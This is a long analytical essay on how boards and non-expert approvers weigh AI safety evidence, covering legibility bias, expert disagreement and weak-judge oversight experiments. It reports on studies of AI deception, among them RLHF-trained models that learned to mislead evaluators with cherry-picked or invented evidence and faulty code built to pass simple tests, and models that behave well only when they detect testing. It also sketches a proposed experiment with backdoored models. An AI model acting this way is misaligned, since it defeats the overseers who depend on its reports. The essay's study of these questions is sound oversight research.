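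In a related finding, Hsee (1998) reported that people judging one option at a time can prefer the one with less, such as seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup instead of eight ounces in a large one. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people and found the effect in all three, although in one it was less than half the original size. They found weaker support for the other half of Hsee's claim, that people who see both options prefer the one with more.

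### Charities judged by their overheads

Donors face a similar problem when they read one charity's appeal. Suppose one charity spends 5% of its income on administration and cures two people for every $1,000 it receives, while another spends 40% and cures six. The second charity does three times as much good per dollar, but a donor who sees only its appeal will notice the 40% and may not know whether six cures is a lot.

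Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found that people strongly prefer charities with low overheads, but base their donations on cost-effectiveness when they see two charities together. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the main experiment with charities for people and for animals, and found the same pattern.

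Caviola and colleagues use "evaluability bias" to mean weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate, which is very close to legibility bias. They found that people also seem to value low overheads for their own sake, so not all of the preference for them is a mistake about effectiveness. They also found that overheads are easier to judge as a ratio, because a ratio has a built-in reference point. A donor who reads "5%" knows without research that it is near the bottom of the scale.

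### Approving one system at a time

An approver usually considers one AI system at a time, much as Hsee's students considered one applicant. A board may learn that a model scored 59% on a virology test. The score is legible in that any member can repeat it, but few can tell whether it is alarming. The board may therefore rely on something that needs no comparison, such as a security certificate or a demonstration in which the model refused a dangerous request.

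Percentages make it harder for non-experts to notice what a test result means for safety. A 99% refusal rate looks excellent because it is close to 100%, even if an attacker needs only one success. A virology score of 59% looks like a mediocre exam mark, even if most specialists would score lower.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that organisational leaders rely on benchmarks "because they are scalable and quantitative". They give the example of an "11% hallucination rate" (how often a model makes things up), which leaves a manager wondering 11% of what and for which users. They are arguing for a testing programme that they are building themselves, and they report no experiment on how leaders interpret scores.

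The obvious remedy is to print the missing comparison next to the score, as Reed and colleagues did when they added human experts' results to Gemini's. The exam study suggests that a danger threshold alone would help less. A board that knows only the threshold may treat all scores below it as equally safe.

Comparing two systems side by side can show which is safer without showing that either is safe enough, and it can draw attention to a difference that doesn't matter. In another of Hsee's studies, 112 students considered two programmers for a job using a specialised computer language. One had written 70 programs in the language, and the other had written 10 but had better grades. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the one who had written 70 programs. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. The study didn't establish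 which candidate would have done the job better.

Developers can also choose to have their model judged alone or alongside others, whichever suits them. Hsee advised manufacturers and job candidates to seek a direct comparison if their advantage was hard to evaluate and to avoid one if it was easy to see. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model has an impressive certificate but middling results when attacked would prefer to have it judged alone.

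### Equations, brain scans and other impressive additions

So far the hard-to-judge attribute has been the one people neglect. Sometimes people give extra credit to things they can't understand at all.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. For each participant, one abstract had an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but participants tended to rate that abstract as better research. Eriksson did not find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

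One explanation is that these participants could see that the equation was nonsense. Eriksson also considered that people may "always tend to become impressed by what they do not understand", whatever the field (quoted in Drum, 2012, *How Technical Sounding Nonsense Can Boost Your Career Prospects*). If so, a mathematician might recognise the equation as nonsense but still be impressed by meaningless biology. The head of an AI company reading a virology report could be in the same position.

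Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neuroscience in 2008. They gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular, and added an irrelevant remark about the brain to half of them. Three groups rated the explanations from −3 to +3: 81 adults without relevant training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. Among the untrained adults, the remark raised the average rating of circular explanations from about −0.7 to about +0.2 but made little difference to ratings of good ones. It also swayed the students, even after a term of neuroscience teaching. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations.

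Other researchers have since reproduced this result. In 2015 Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins repeated it with 322 people and found that longer explanations also got higher ratings, separately from the effect of the neuroscience. Length and jargon raise the same worry when AI systems argue before a weak judge. They then asked 255 people to compare a good explanation with a bad one. People usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain, so side-by-side comparison doesn't always help non-experts choose the better explanation. In a third study, a plain reference to the brain worked as well as technical jargon.

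There is weaker evidence that pictures and charts make claims more persuasive. An early study suggested that printing a brain scan beside an article made its reasoning seem sounder, but Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that adding a trivial chart to a text about a drug made people much more likely to believe the drug worked. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried four times to reproduce this result and could not. If anything, the chart helped people understand the text slightly better.

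These experiments suggest that non-experts can be impressed by work they find hard to understand. Eriksson's equation made the abstract harder to follow, but readers could easily see that the abstract contained mathematics, which suggests serious work. An eighty-page safety report can likewise impress an approver who reads only the summary, much as the Nimrod safety case impressed people by its bulk.

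### Fact-checkers and the credibility of numbers

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 208 people assessed eight claims with help from an AI fact-checker. The system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and some participants also got a written explanation. Everyone could open two documents that the verdict was based on, but the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

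Some participants guessed a document's reliability from its format, language and especially statistics. One wrote that "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", they would usually side with the AI. Participants could not see who the sources were, so Warren and colleagues concluded that the credibility came from "the presence of numbers alone".

That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on their reading of written comments, and they quoted just one. They didn't compare documents with and without numbers. They had also told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, which might explain why the commenter they quoted thought the sources respectable.

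The experiment's other results are more encouraging. Non-experts followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas at most 28% of people clicked the links in earlier studies that linked to outside websites. Putting the documents in the same window may explain much of the difference.

Written explanations made participants less likely to open the evidence, which was two short documents. Without an explanation, 83% opened both, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups with explanations did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. But a board member who skips the appendix to a system card because the summary seems sufficient may miss much more than these participants did.

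### Certificates and proofs

If legibility dominated people's judgement, a certificate from a familiar organisation should win more trust than a mathematical proof that hardly anyone can read. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an automated adviser with no quality assurance. A second group had the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, known in Germany for inspecting cars. A third had it with a formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software does what its designers specified. A fourth group had a human adviser.

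| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a significant effect on trust or investment. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median for the verified adviser and suggest that such assurances might influence behaviour without people noticing. But a gap of this size could easily be chance, and people who reported more trust also tended to invest more, so the experiment doesn't establish that investment diverges from reported trust.

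Participants felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one without quality assurance, but they trusted it no more. They reacted more strongly to the adviser's past returns than to a proof, although the returns were much less informative. Tausch and colleagues told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They told both groups that the market was partly responsible. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 and the second at 3.4.

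Ignoring the certificate may have been reasonable, because the description stated that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. The researchers barely explained what a formal proof was, and a reader who can't interpret a proof has good reason to discount it. Also, nobody stood to gain or lose real money.

Other research on labels for AI has given mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that certification seals generally had no effect on trust, but increased it among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants understood seals for mathematical verification the least and wanted them the most. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) mentions another study in which labels increased trust.

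Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who work with AI or have an interest in it, and showed them labels modelled on the energy ratings on household appliances. The labels covered matters such as energy use and accuracy. One interviewee said the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately", which makes a label attractive but also dangerous if it covers the wrong thing. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, but this doesn't show that they gave the labels too much weight.

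Together, the certificate studies count against a simple version of legibility bias, in which people trust anything with a familiar stamp. They are compatible with a narrower version, in which a stamp matters when people already trust its issuer.

### Why officials like figures they can defend

These experiments all concern what people believe. In his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter gave a different reason for relying on figures. He argued that officials turn to fixed numerical rules when outsiders can attack their decisions and they lack the standing to answer "because I judged it best". He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", because a calculation makes a decision look like one that anybody would have reached.

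One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From 1936, federal law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies fought the Corps over particular projects, and in response it made its calculations more detailed and more uniform. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they came from elite schools, had much higher standing and could rely more on their own discretion. In Britain in 1853, leading actuaries told a parliamentary committee that nobody could use a fixed rule to determine whether an insurance company was sound, because doing so required expert judgement.

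An official in Porter's account may know perfectly well that a number is weak. In the earlier example, a system has an 18.3% chance of being unsafe after a pass on the simple Test A, and a 6.7% chance after an expert reads a clean result from the long Investigation B. Suppose that if an approved system causes harm, the approver suffers 2 units of blame for having relied on A, which everyone recognises, and 10 for having relied on B, which no journalist or senator can follow. The expected blame is then

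A: 0.183 × 2 ≈ 0.37

B: 0.067 × 10 = 0.67

An approver who cares mainly about blame will prefer A even while correctly believing that B is better evidence. This is still legibility bias, since A gets more weight in the decision than it deserves because it is easy to present. But it needs a different remedy from misperception. Printing experts' scores beside the model's would help an approver who had misunderstood the model's score, but not one who understood it and was worried about being blamed at a hearing.

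Defensible figures also protect the public. A rule that anyone can check makes it harder for an official to favour a friend's company, and an approver who has to justify every decision in numbers can't approve a system without scrutiny. Porter's argument implies that a regulator who can be sued will rely on scores more than a founder who controls the board and may use personal judgement instead. His evidence is historical, and it can't show how much of a particular approver's preference for scores comes from fear of criticism and how much from misreading.

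### An experiment on real approvers

None of the experiments above tested company directors or officials on evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous. Tausch and colleagues suggest studying professionals, such as people who buy automated advisers for banks, because they might respond differently to a proof. Directors have more experience than students and more time than online volunteers, but they also have more to lose from a decision that looks foolish.

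A suitable experiment would need AI systems whose safety the researchers already knew. They could train several hundred small models and give a fifth of them a hidden fault, such as providing harmful help to anyone who types a secret phrase. They would then run a weak test and a strong investigation on every model and count how often safe and unsafe ones passed, which gives the likelihood ratio of each. Suppose the ratios for a pass matched those of Test A and Investigation B. The researchers would write up each result in two ways:

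| | Easy to grasp | Hard to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test (likelihood ratio 1.12) | One score and a bar chart | The same result in a long technical report |
| Strong investigation (likelihood ratio 3.5) | A one-page summary with a clear verdict | The same result in a long technical report |

About 300 directors, risk officers, regulators and legislative staff would each judge eight systems, knowing that 20% of the systems in the experiment were unsafe. For each one they would estimate the chance that it was unsafe and decide whether to approve it. The main outcome would be how far the evidence moved them, compared with how far it should have:

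weight given = (odds of safe to unsafe after ÷ odds before) ÷ likelihood ratio

Someone who sees a pass on the weak test and lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 10% has raised the odds of safety from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. Dividing this by 1.12, the factor the test justified, gives 2.0. A correct response to a pass would give 1, so that person has moved the odds about twice as far as the test justified.

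The researchers would also have to ask readers what result each document described, so that they could lower the likelihood ratio to allow for misreading, as in the earlier example. After this correction, legibility bias would show up as readers giving more weight to the easy version of a result than to the hard version of the same result.

To separate misperception from Porter's motive, defensibility, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants that their decisions would stay private, and the other half that they would have to defend theirs before a panel with reporters present. If both halves gave the same estimates of danger but the second half based more of its approvals on the easy-to-grasp evidence, defensibility would be the likely reason. If the private half's estimates were already skewed, participants would have misjudged the evidence.

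Three hundred busy approvers would be hard to recruit, and a mock panel is less frightening than a real one. A fault that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to detect than an accidental one, so the likelihood ratios might not apply to commercial models. That matters less for a study of how people interpret evidence than for a study of the tests themselves.

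## When a non-expert can reasonably believe an expert

An approver who can't interpret a safety report can ask an expert, but experts may disagree. Suppose a board has to decide whether to release a model, and none of its members can check what experts tell them about it. The developer's head of safety testing says the model is safe. An outside evaluator who has spent six weeks with it says it isn't, because it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

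Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He calls this the novice/2-experts problem. The philosopher John Hardwig had written that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think those reasons are good. These grounds could come from the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, or their track records.

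### Winning the argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't check it and exoteric if the novice can. "The model's internal activity shows no sign of deception" is esoteric for most boards, and "the testers had two days" is exoteric. Experts argue largely from esoteric statements, and even a novice who accepted those statements couldn't easily tell how strongly they support the conclusion. So a board will rarely learn from the arguments alone which expert is right.

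It may still learn something from how the exchange goes. If the evaluator has an answer to every point the developer makes, and the developer has none to the evaluator's, the best explanation may be that the evaluator knows more. Goldman regards this as only indirect evidence. The board has to infer greater expertise from the performance, and then infer from greater expertise that the evaluator is probably right about this model. A polished speaker can defeat the first inference, and an expert who knows more can still be wrong about the case at hand. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled at debate. (Researchers have tried out two-sided argument on weak judges in experiments.)

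Confidentiality makes an exchange about a frontier model even harder to judge. An outside evaluator bound by terms like those METR accepted at Anthropic might have an excellent reply but be unable to give it, and the board could easily conclude that the evaluator had no answer.

### Five experts who agree

The board might instead ask other specialists and find that four more side with the developer. As a warning, Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

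The mathematics is short. Let X and Y each stand for an expert saying that the system is safe. The likelihood ratio of hearing both is

[P(X | safe) / P(X | unsafe)] × [P(Y | X, safe) / P(Y | X, unsafe)]

If Y always repeats X, the second bracket is 1 divided by 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the system is safe. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

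In the table below, the chance that the system is unsafe starts at 20%, and an expert who judges independently calls 80% of safe systems safe, but also 40% of unsafe ones. The figures are illustrative.

| Who says the system is safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance unsafe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 11.1% |
| Five experts, four of whom always repeat the other | 2 | 11.1% |
| Five experts, four of whom repeat the other half the time and otherwise judge for themselves | 5.5 | 4.4% |
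| Five experts who all judge for themselves | 32 | 0.8% |

If two equally accurate outsiders also judge the system for themselves and both call it unsafe, a board that assumes all seven experts are independent will put the chance of danger at 6.6%. If four of the five supporters are repeating a colleague, the board should put it at 53%. Goldman makes the general point that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent.

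Even experts who have never met aren't independent if they rely on the same data. If all they know about a system is that it passed the weak Test A from the earlier example, agreement among even a thousand of them can't be stronger evidence than the test result, which has a ratio of 1.12.

This is a serious problem for frontier AI because many of the people with hands-on knowledge of a model work for the company that built it. They rely on the same test results, report to the same managers, and may own shares in the company. Few outsiders get enough access to form an independent view. METR was one of the exceptions when it reviewed Anthropic's February report, because it could draw on its own tests. Its agreement supports the report much more strongly than agreement from a reviewer who had only read it.

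Goldman also allows for a critic who starts from a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague missed, and finds that they fail. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, goes further and denies that dependent agreement is generally worthless, arguing that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation above also treats each expert's reliability as known. When it isn't known, the fact that four capable specialists each chose to defer to the same colleague is some evidence that the colleague is good, though weaker evidence if the colleague is also their boss.

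### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods those experts consider fundamental. Credentials are most useful in fields that have settled on their methods. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but there is no established qualification for judging whether a model would deceive its supervisors.

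Interests are easier for a board to examine. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. (Companies may choose to sponsor analyses of their better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

A biased expert can still be informative, especially when their judgment goes against their bias. Suppose the developer's own expert calls 98% of safe systems safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. If the board starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, hearing "safe" from this expert should lower that only to 17%, while hearing "unsafe" should raise it to 71%. A board should therefore discount its own staff's reassurance much more than their warnings.

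Outside critics have interests too, such as grants and reputations. Levy points out that in long-running disputes each side accuses the other of bias, and it can take expertise to judge whose incentives bias them more.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can see that without learning astronomy.

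Predictions about rare disasters don't work like this. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Five years without a catastrophe favours the second expert by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05:

0.9999⁵ / 0.99⁵ ≈ 1.05

It would take about 230 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10. An approver could track experts' predictions on questions that are settled sooner, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month of launch, but someone who predicts that well may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a model will act against its operators. Precautions are also hard to evaluate. Levy gives the example of a driver who can tell that the new brake pads a mechanic fitted work, but not whether the car needed them. Similarly, a board that delays a launch on an expert's advice and then sees nothing go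 wrong can't tell whether the delay was needed.

### Anderson's public tests

Anderson (2011) is more hopeful, arguing in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that people with a high-school education and a web browser can judge whom to believe even when they can't judge the science. In her view, they should ask whether a speaker has relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to criticism from other experts, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field.

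Her test of responsiveness needs no technical knowledge. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no fossils of transitional forms. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim, which anyone can see is no answer. A board could notice the same thing if a developer said that a red team had found no danger, a critic pointed out that the team had only two days, and the developer just repeated the finding.

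Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, using what she could reach from the first few results of a web search. In one survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The organizers of a rival petition claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signatories said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences.

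A new AI model has no comparable literature. A few teams may have studied it for several weeks, and much of what they found may be confidential. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, but in the meantime an approver has to either release the model or hold it back. Her test of openness is also hard to apply. She distrusts people who refuse to share data "for no good reason", but a developer may have a good reason to withhold details about pathogens.

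She accepts that people who can apply her criteria often don't. In research she describes, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. An executive who badly wants to launch might be just as selective about whose credentials to believe.

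Levy thinks there is a more basic problem than motivation, because novices lack the expertise needed to apply the criteria properly. To judge whether a consensus is reliable, a novice must know whether the experts who share it depend too much on one another. But scientists always rely heavily on colleagues, and how much reliance is healthy varies by field. In a lasting dispute, both sides can usually produce someone with excellent credentials. Levy concludes that people use such criteria to extend trust they already have, so careful checking will lead them to good experts if they trust good institutions and mislead them if they trust bad ones.

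This objection seems right about disputes in which a capable opponent has prepared for every test. It is less damaging for a board than for a television viewer, because a board can question both experts for as long as it likes, pay for a new investigation and make access for outsiders a condition of release. Anderson's test of responsiveness would still identify only those who don't bother to answer.

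### When experts must explain themselves

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that requiring experts to justify every conclusion in terms the approver understands, instead of trusting them, can damage the expertise the approver needs. Experts often have reasons that non-experts can't follow, including trained hunches that the experts can't put into words. Experts who are pressed to give reasons that outsiders accept will change what they say or do.

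Nguyen distinguishes three effects that could easily appear in a safety team. For example, an experienced tester may think a model's answers are subtly evasive but have no score to prove it. In "deception", she acts on her hunch and invents a more presentable reason for the paperwork. In "limitation", she raises only worries she can support with something the board will accept, so she doesn't raise this one. In "guidance", she starts looking for whatever produces good charts and eventually stops noticing evasive answers. In the earlier example, the safety team shifted its hours towards automated tests because management rewarded the scores. Nguyen thinks a clear public score can shift people's attention in this way even without a reward.

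His cases come from outside AI. Members of Congress attacked America's national arts agency because plays it had funded did poorly at the box office. Anyone can understand public box office figures, but judging artistic merit takes experience. The US State Department's reports on sex trafficking counted arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could appear to be failing. These cases make the mechanism believable, but we can't tell from them how often it outweighs the benefits of oversight.

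The case for transparency is strong too, and Nguyen accepts much of it. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell an expert acting on subtle reasons from one doing a friend a favour. Jeremy Bentham wanted the law to presume that officials would abuse their power if they could. Nguyen thinks surveillance is most justified when those being watched are likely to be biased and those watching are careful, and that the most serious matters may require a lot of it. A company with billions at stake in a launch is a good candidate for such surveillance.

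We also have reason to doubt some of the hunches that Nguyen wants to protect. He gives the example of a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill. Paediatricians soon find out whether such a judgment was right, and they do so thousands of times over a career, but a tester who senses that a model would act against its operators may never find out. The tester's hunch could be a good reason to investigate further but a poor reason, by itself, to block a release.

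Nguyen's argument mainly concerns explaining things to the public. Experts lose less when they answer to other experts, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the overseers, who may be captured by the industry. Publishing more doesn't remove this dependence either. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the usual ways of explaining government algorithms promise to empower people but create troubling forms of dependence among citizens, officials and AI experts.

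### O'Neill on accountability

Nguyen was developing a remark by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who said in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". O'Neill still wanted professionals to be scrutinised. In the third lecture, *Called to Account*, she examined whether the new systems of monitoring and enforcement had worked, and she proposed "intelligent accountability" instead. Professionals would explain what they had done, including their failures, to people with enough independence, time and experience to assess and report on it, a judgement she thought standard performance indicators couldn't replace.

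She also wants trust to vary from case to case. A later lecture, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, contrasts general attitudes towards a profession with judgements about particular people. A board that followed this advice would decide separately whether to trust its safety team about pathogens, where the team may have excellent virologists, and about deception, where nobody may have a reliable test.

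### Deferring, inspecting and delegating

Deference is most reasonable on technical questions where several experts have reached the same answer independently, at least some of them have no stake in it, and they have answered the main objections. Agreement among a developer's staff doesn't meet that standard. Experts' technical skill also gives them no special authority to decide how much danger is acceptable. Virologists can estimate the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, but that doesn't qualify them to decide what chance the public should bear. Nguyen makes a similar point about software that predicts reoffending, since being able to build it doesn't make someone an expert on fairness.

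Non-experts can reasonably inspect the parts of the evidence that don't take expertise to understand. A board member can find out how many tests the developer ran, how long the outside testers had, who paid them, what the developer redacted and whether anyone answered the critics. Bad answers are a sound reason to give the model's test results less weight, though good answers don't establish that the model is safe. It is much harder to defend non-experts interpreting the results themselves, particularly an executive who understood the science twenty years ago and has only an hour to review them.

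For everything else, the approver needs institutions. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of following a chain of trust from experts anyone can check to experts only specialists can check. People trust engineers because their bridges stay up, the engineers trust materials scientists, and those scientists trust physicists. A board could start with testers who can break a model's safeguards while the board watches, then ask them whose work they rely on for harder questions. The chain gets weaker as it approaches questions about rare catastrophes, because nobody working on those has a record of success to show.

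An independent reviewer with full access, enough time and the right to say what is missing can supply much of what the approver lacks. The approver still has to trust the reviewer, but can check whether those conditions hold without knowing any virology. Without such a reviewer, the board in the example has little basis for choosing between an expert with a stake in the decision who says yes and an outsider poorly placed to judge who says no. The board would then hold the model back if it followed the safety-case rule that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

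## Experiments with weak judges and stronger advisers

Researchers have set up small versions of that board's problem in experiments, mostly to find out whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A weak judge, either a person or an AI model, rules on claims made by a better informed or more capable adviser. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often the judge is wrong, which nobody can do for a real board.

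### One adviser or two

In an experiment on consultancy, the researchers start with a question that has one right and one wrong answer. They assign an adviser, the consultant, to argue for one of the answers, and half the time it is the wrong one. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks questions, and the consultant replies. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

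In debate, two advisers each argue for a different answer and can attack what the other has said. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Much like a consultant, a developer presenting its own safety case knows more than the approver and chooses what to show, and often no one present has both the knowledge and the motive to contradict it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a similar comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a single AI model's answer.

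The parallel isn't exact, because a developer's position isn't assigned at random as the adviser's is. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always defers then does as well as the adviser, so this variant is much harder to improve on. Approvers probably face something in between, since a developer often believes what it argues but also profits if the approver agrees.

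### The early experiments

Much of the early work used questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer these questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let the advisers read the story but hid it from the human judges, who were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

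Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as advisers and again hid the story from the judges. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, right or wrong. Letting the judge question the consultant also made little difference, which is discouraging for a board that relies on an hour of questions after the developer's presentation.

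Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But if the judge could already see all the evidence, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. If the stronger model chose its own side, adding an opponent made the judge more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when it was right, so an opponent can also lead a judge to reject correct answers.

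### Training a model to win approval

In the experiments described so far, nobody had trained the adviser to win this kind of judge's approval. Many commercial models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the training rewards answers like those they liked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

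In one experiment, 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged a model's answers to questions about long stories. Each evaluator saw the story, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide. Evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model's training and 58.5% of the time afterwards, which is worse than chance, although the model had become hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after.

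The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a programming version of the experiment, evaluators tended to check programs with a couple of simple tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests. Evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Later work casts doubt on these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The program that scored the model's answers during training was not given the stories. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but had little chance of learning to give correct ones. Chandna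 and his colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three original set-ups and switched to a newer model, whose accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training.

The critics didn't repeat the human study. The set-up they corrected also wasn't the one that produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%, though that one had the same faults. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the scoring program because people short of time can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many approvers, but the original paper hadn't given this explanation. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about training in which neither the model nor its scorer can establish the truth, but poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The critics accept that training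 on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### The legibility tax

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used a "prover-verifier game" to try to train a model whose answers would be easy to check. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, provided the solution is correct in the "helpful" role or wrong in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on the new sneaky solutions, and the game repeats. Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions become easier to check, including for people under time limits.

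The researchers found that a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one whose solutions also had to be checkable. They called the difference a "legibility tax".

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how many errors the reader then catches. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time, but the reader never spots its mistakes. A more checkable adviser is right only 85% of the time, but the reader catches two thirds of its mistakes. Out of 100 answers, the reader accepts 10 wrong ones from the first adviser and 5 from the second. If the reader caught only a quarter of the second adviser's mistakes, about 11 would get through, and the tax would have bought nothing. (These figures are illustrative.)

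Kirchner's verifier was trained on problems with known answers and on persuasive wrong solutions that the sneaky prover kept producing. A developer that only makes its safety reports easier to read gives its readers no such training, so the reports may become more legible without becoming easier to check.

### Looking for evidence and finding agreement

An approver who distrusts a presentation might do some independent research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well this works when people know that the adviser is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

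In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question an AI model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who consulted it were right 71% of the time (95% interval 68% to 74%), so they would have done better to accept its answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference overall, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

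The second study gave people more time and motivation. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers saw the AI's answer before they began, and it was again right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of AI-written questions to investigate, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% compared with 74% for the others.

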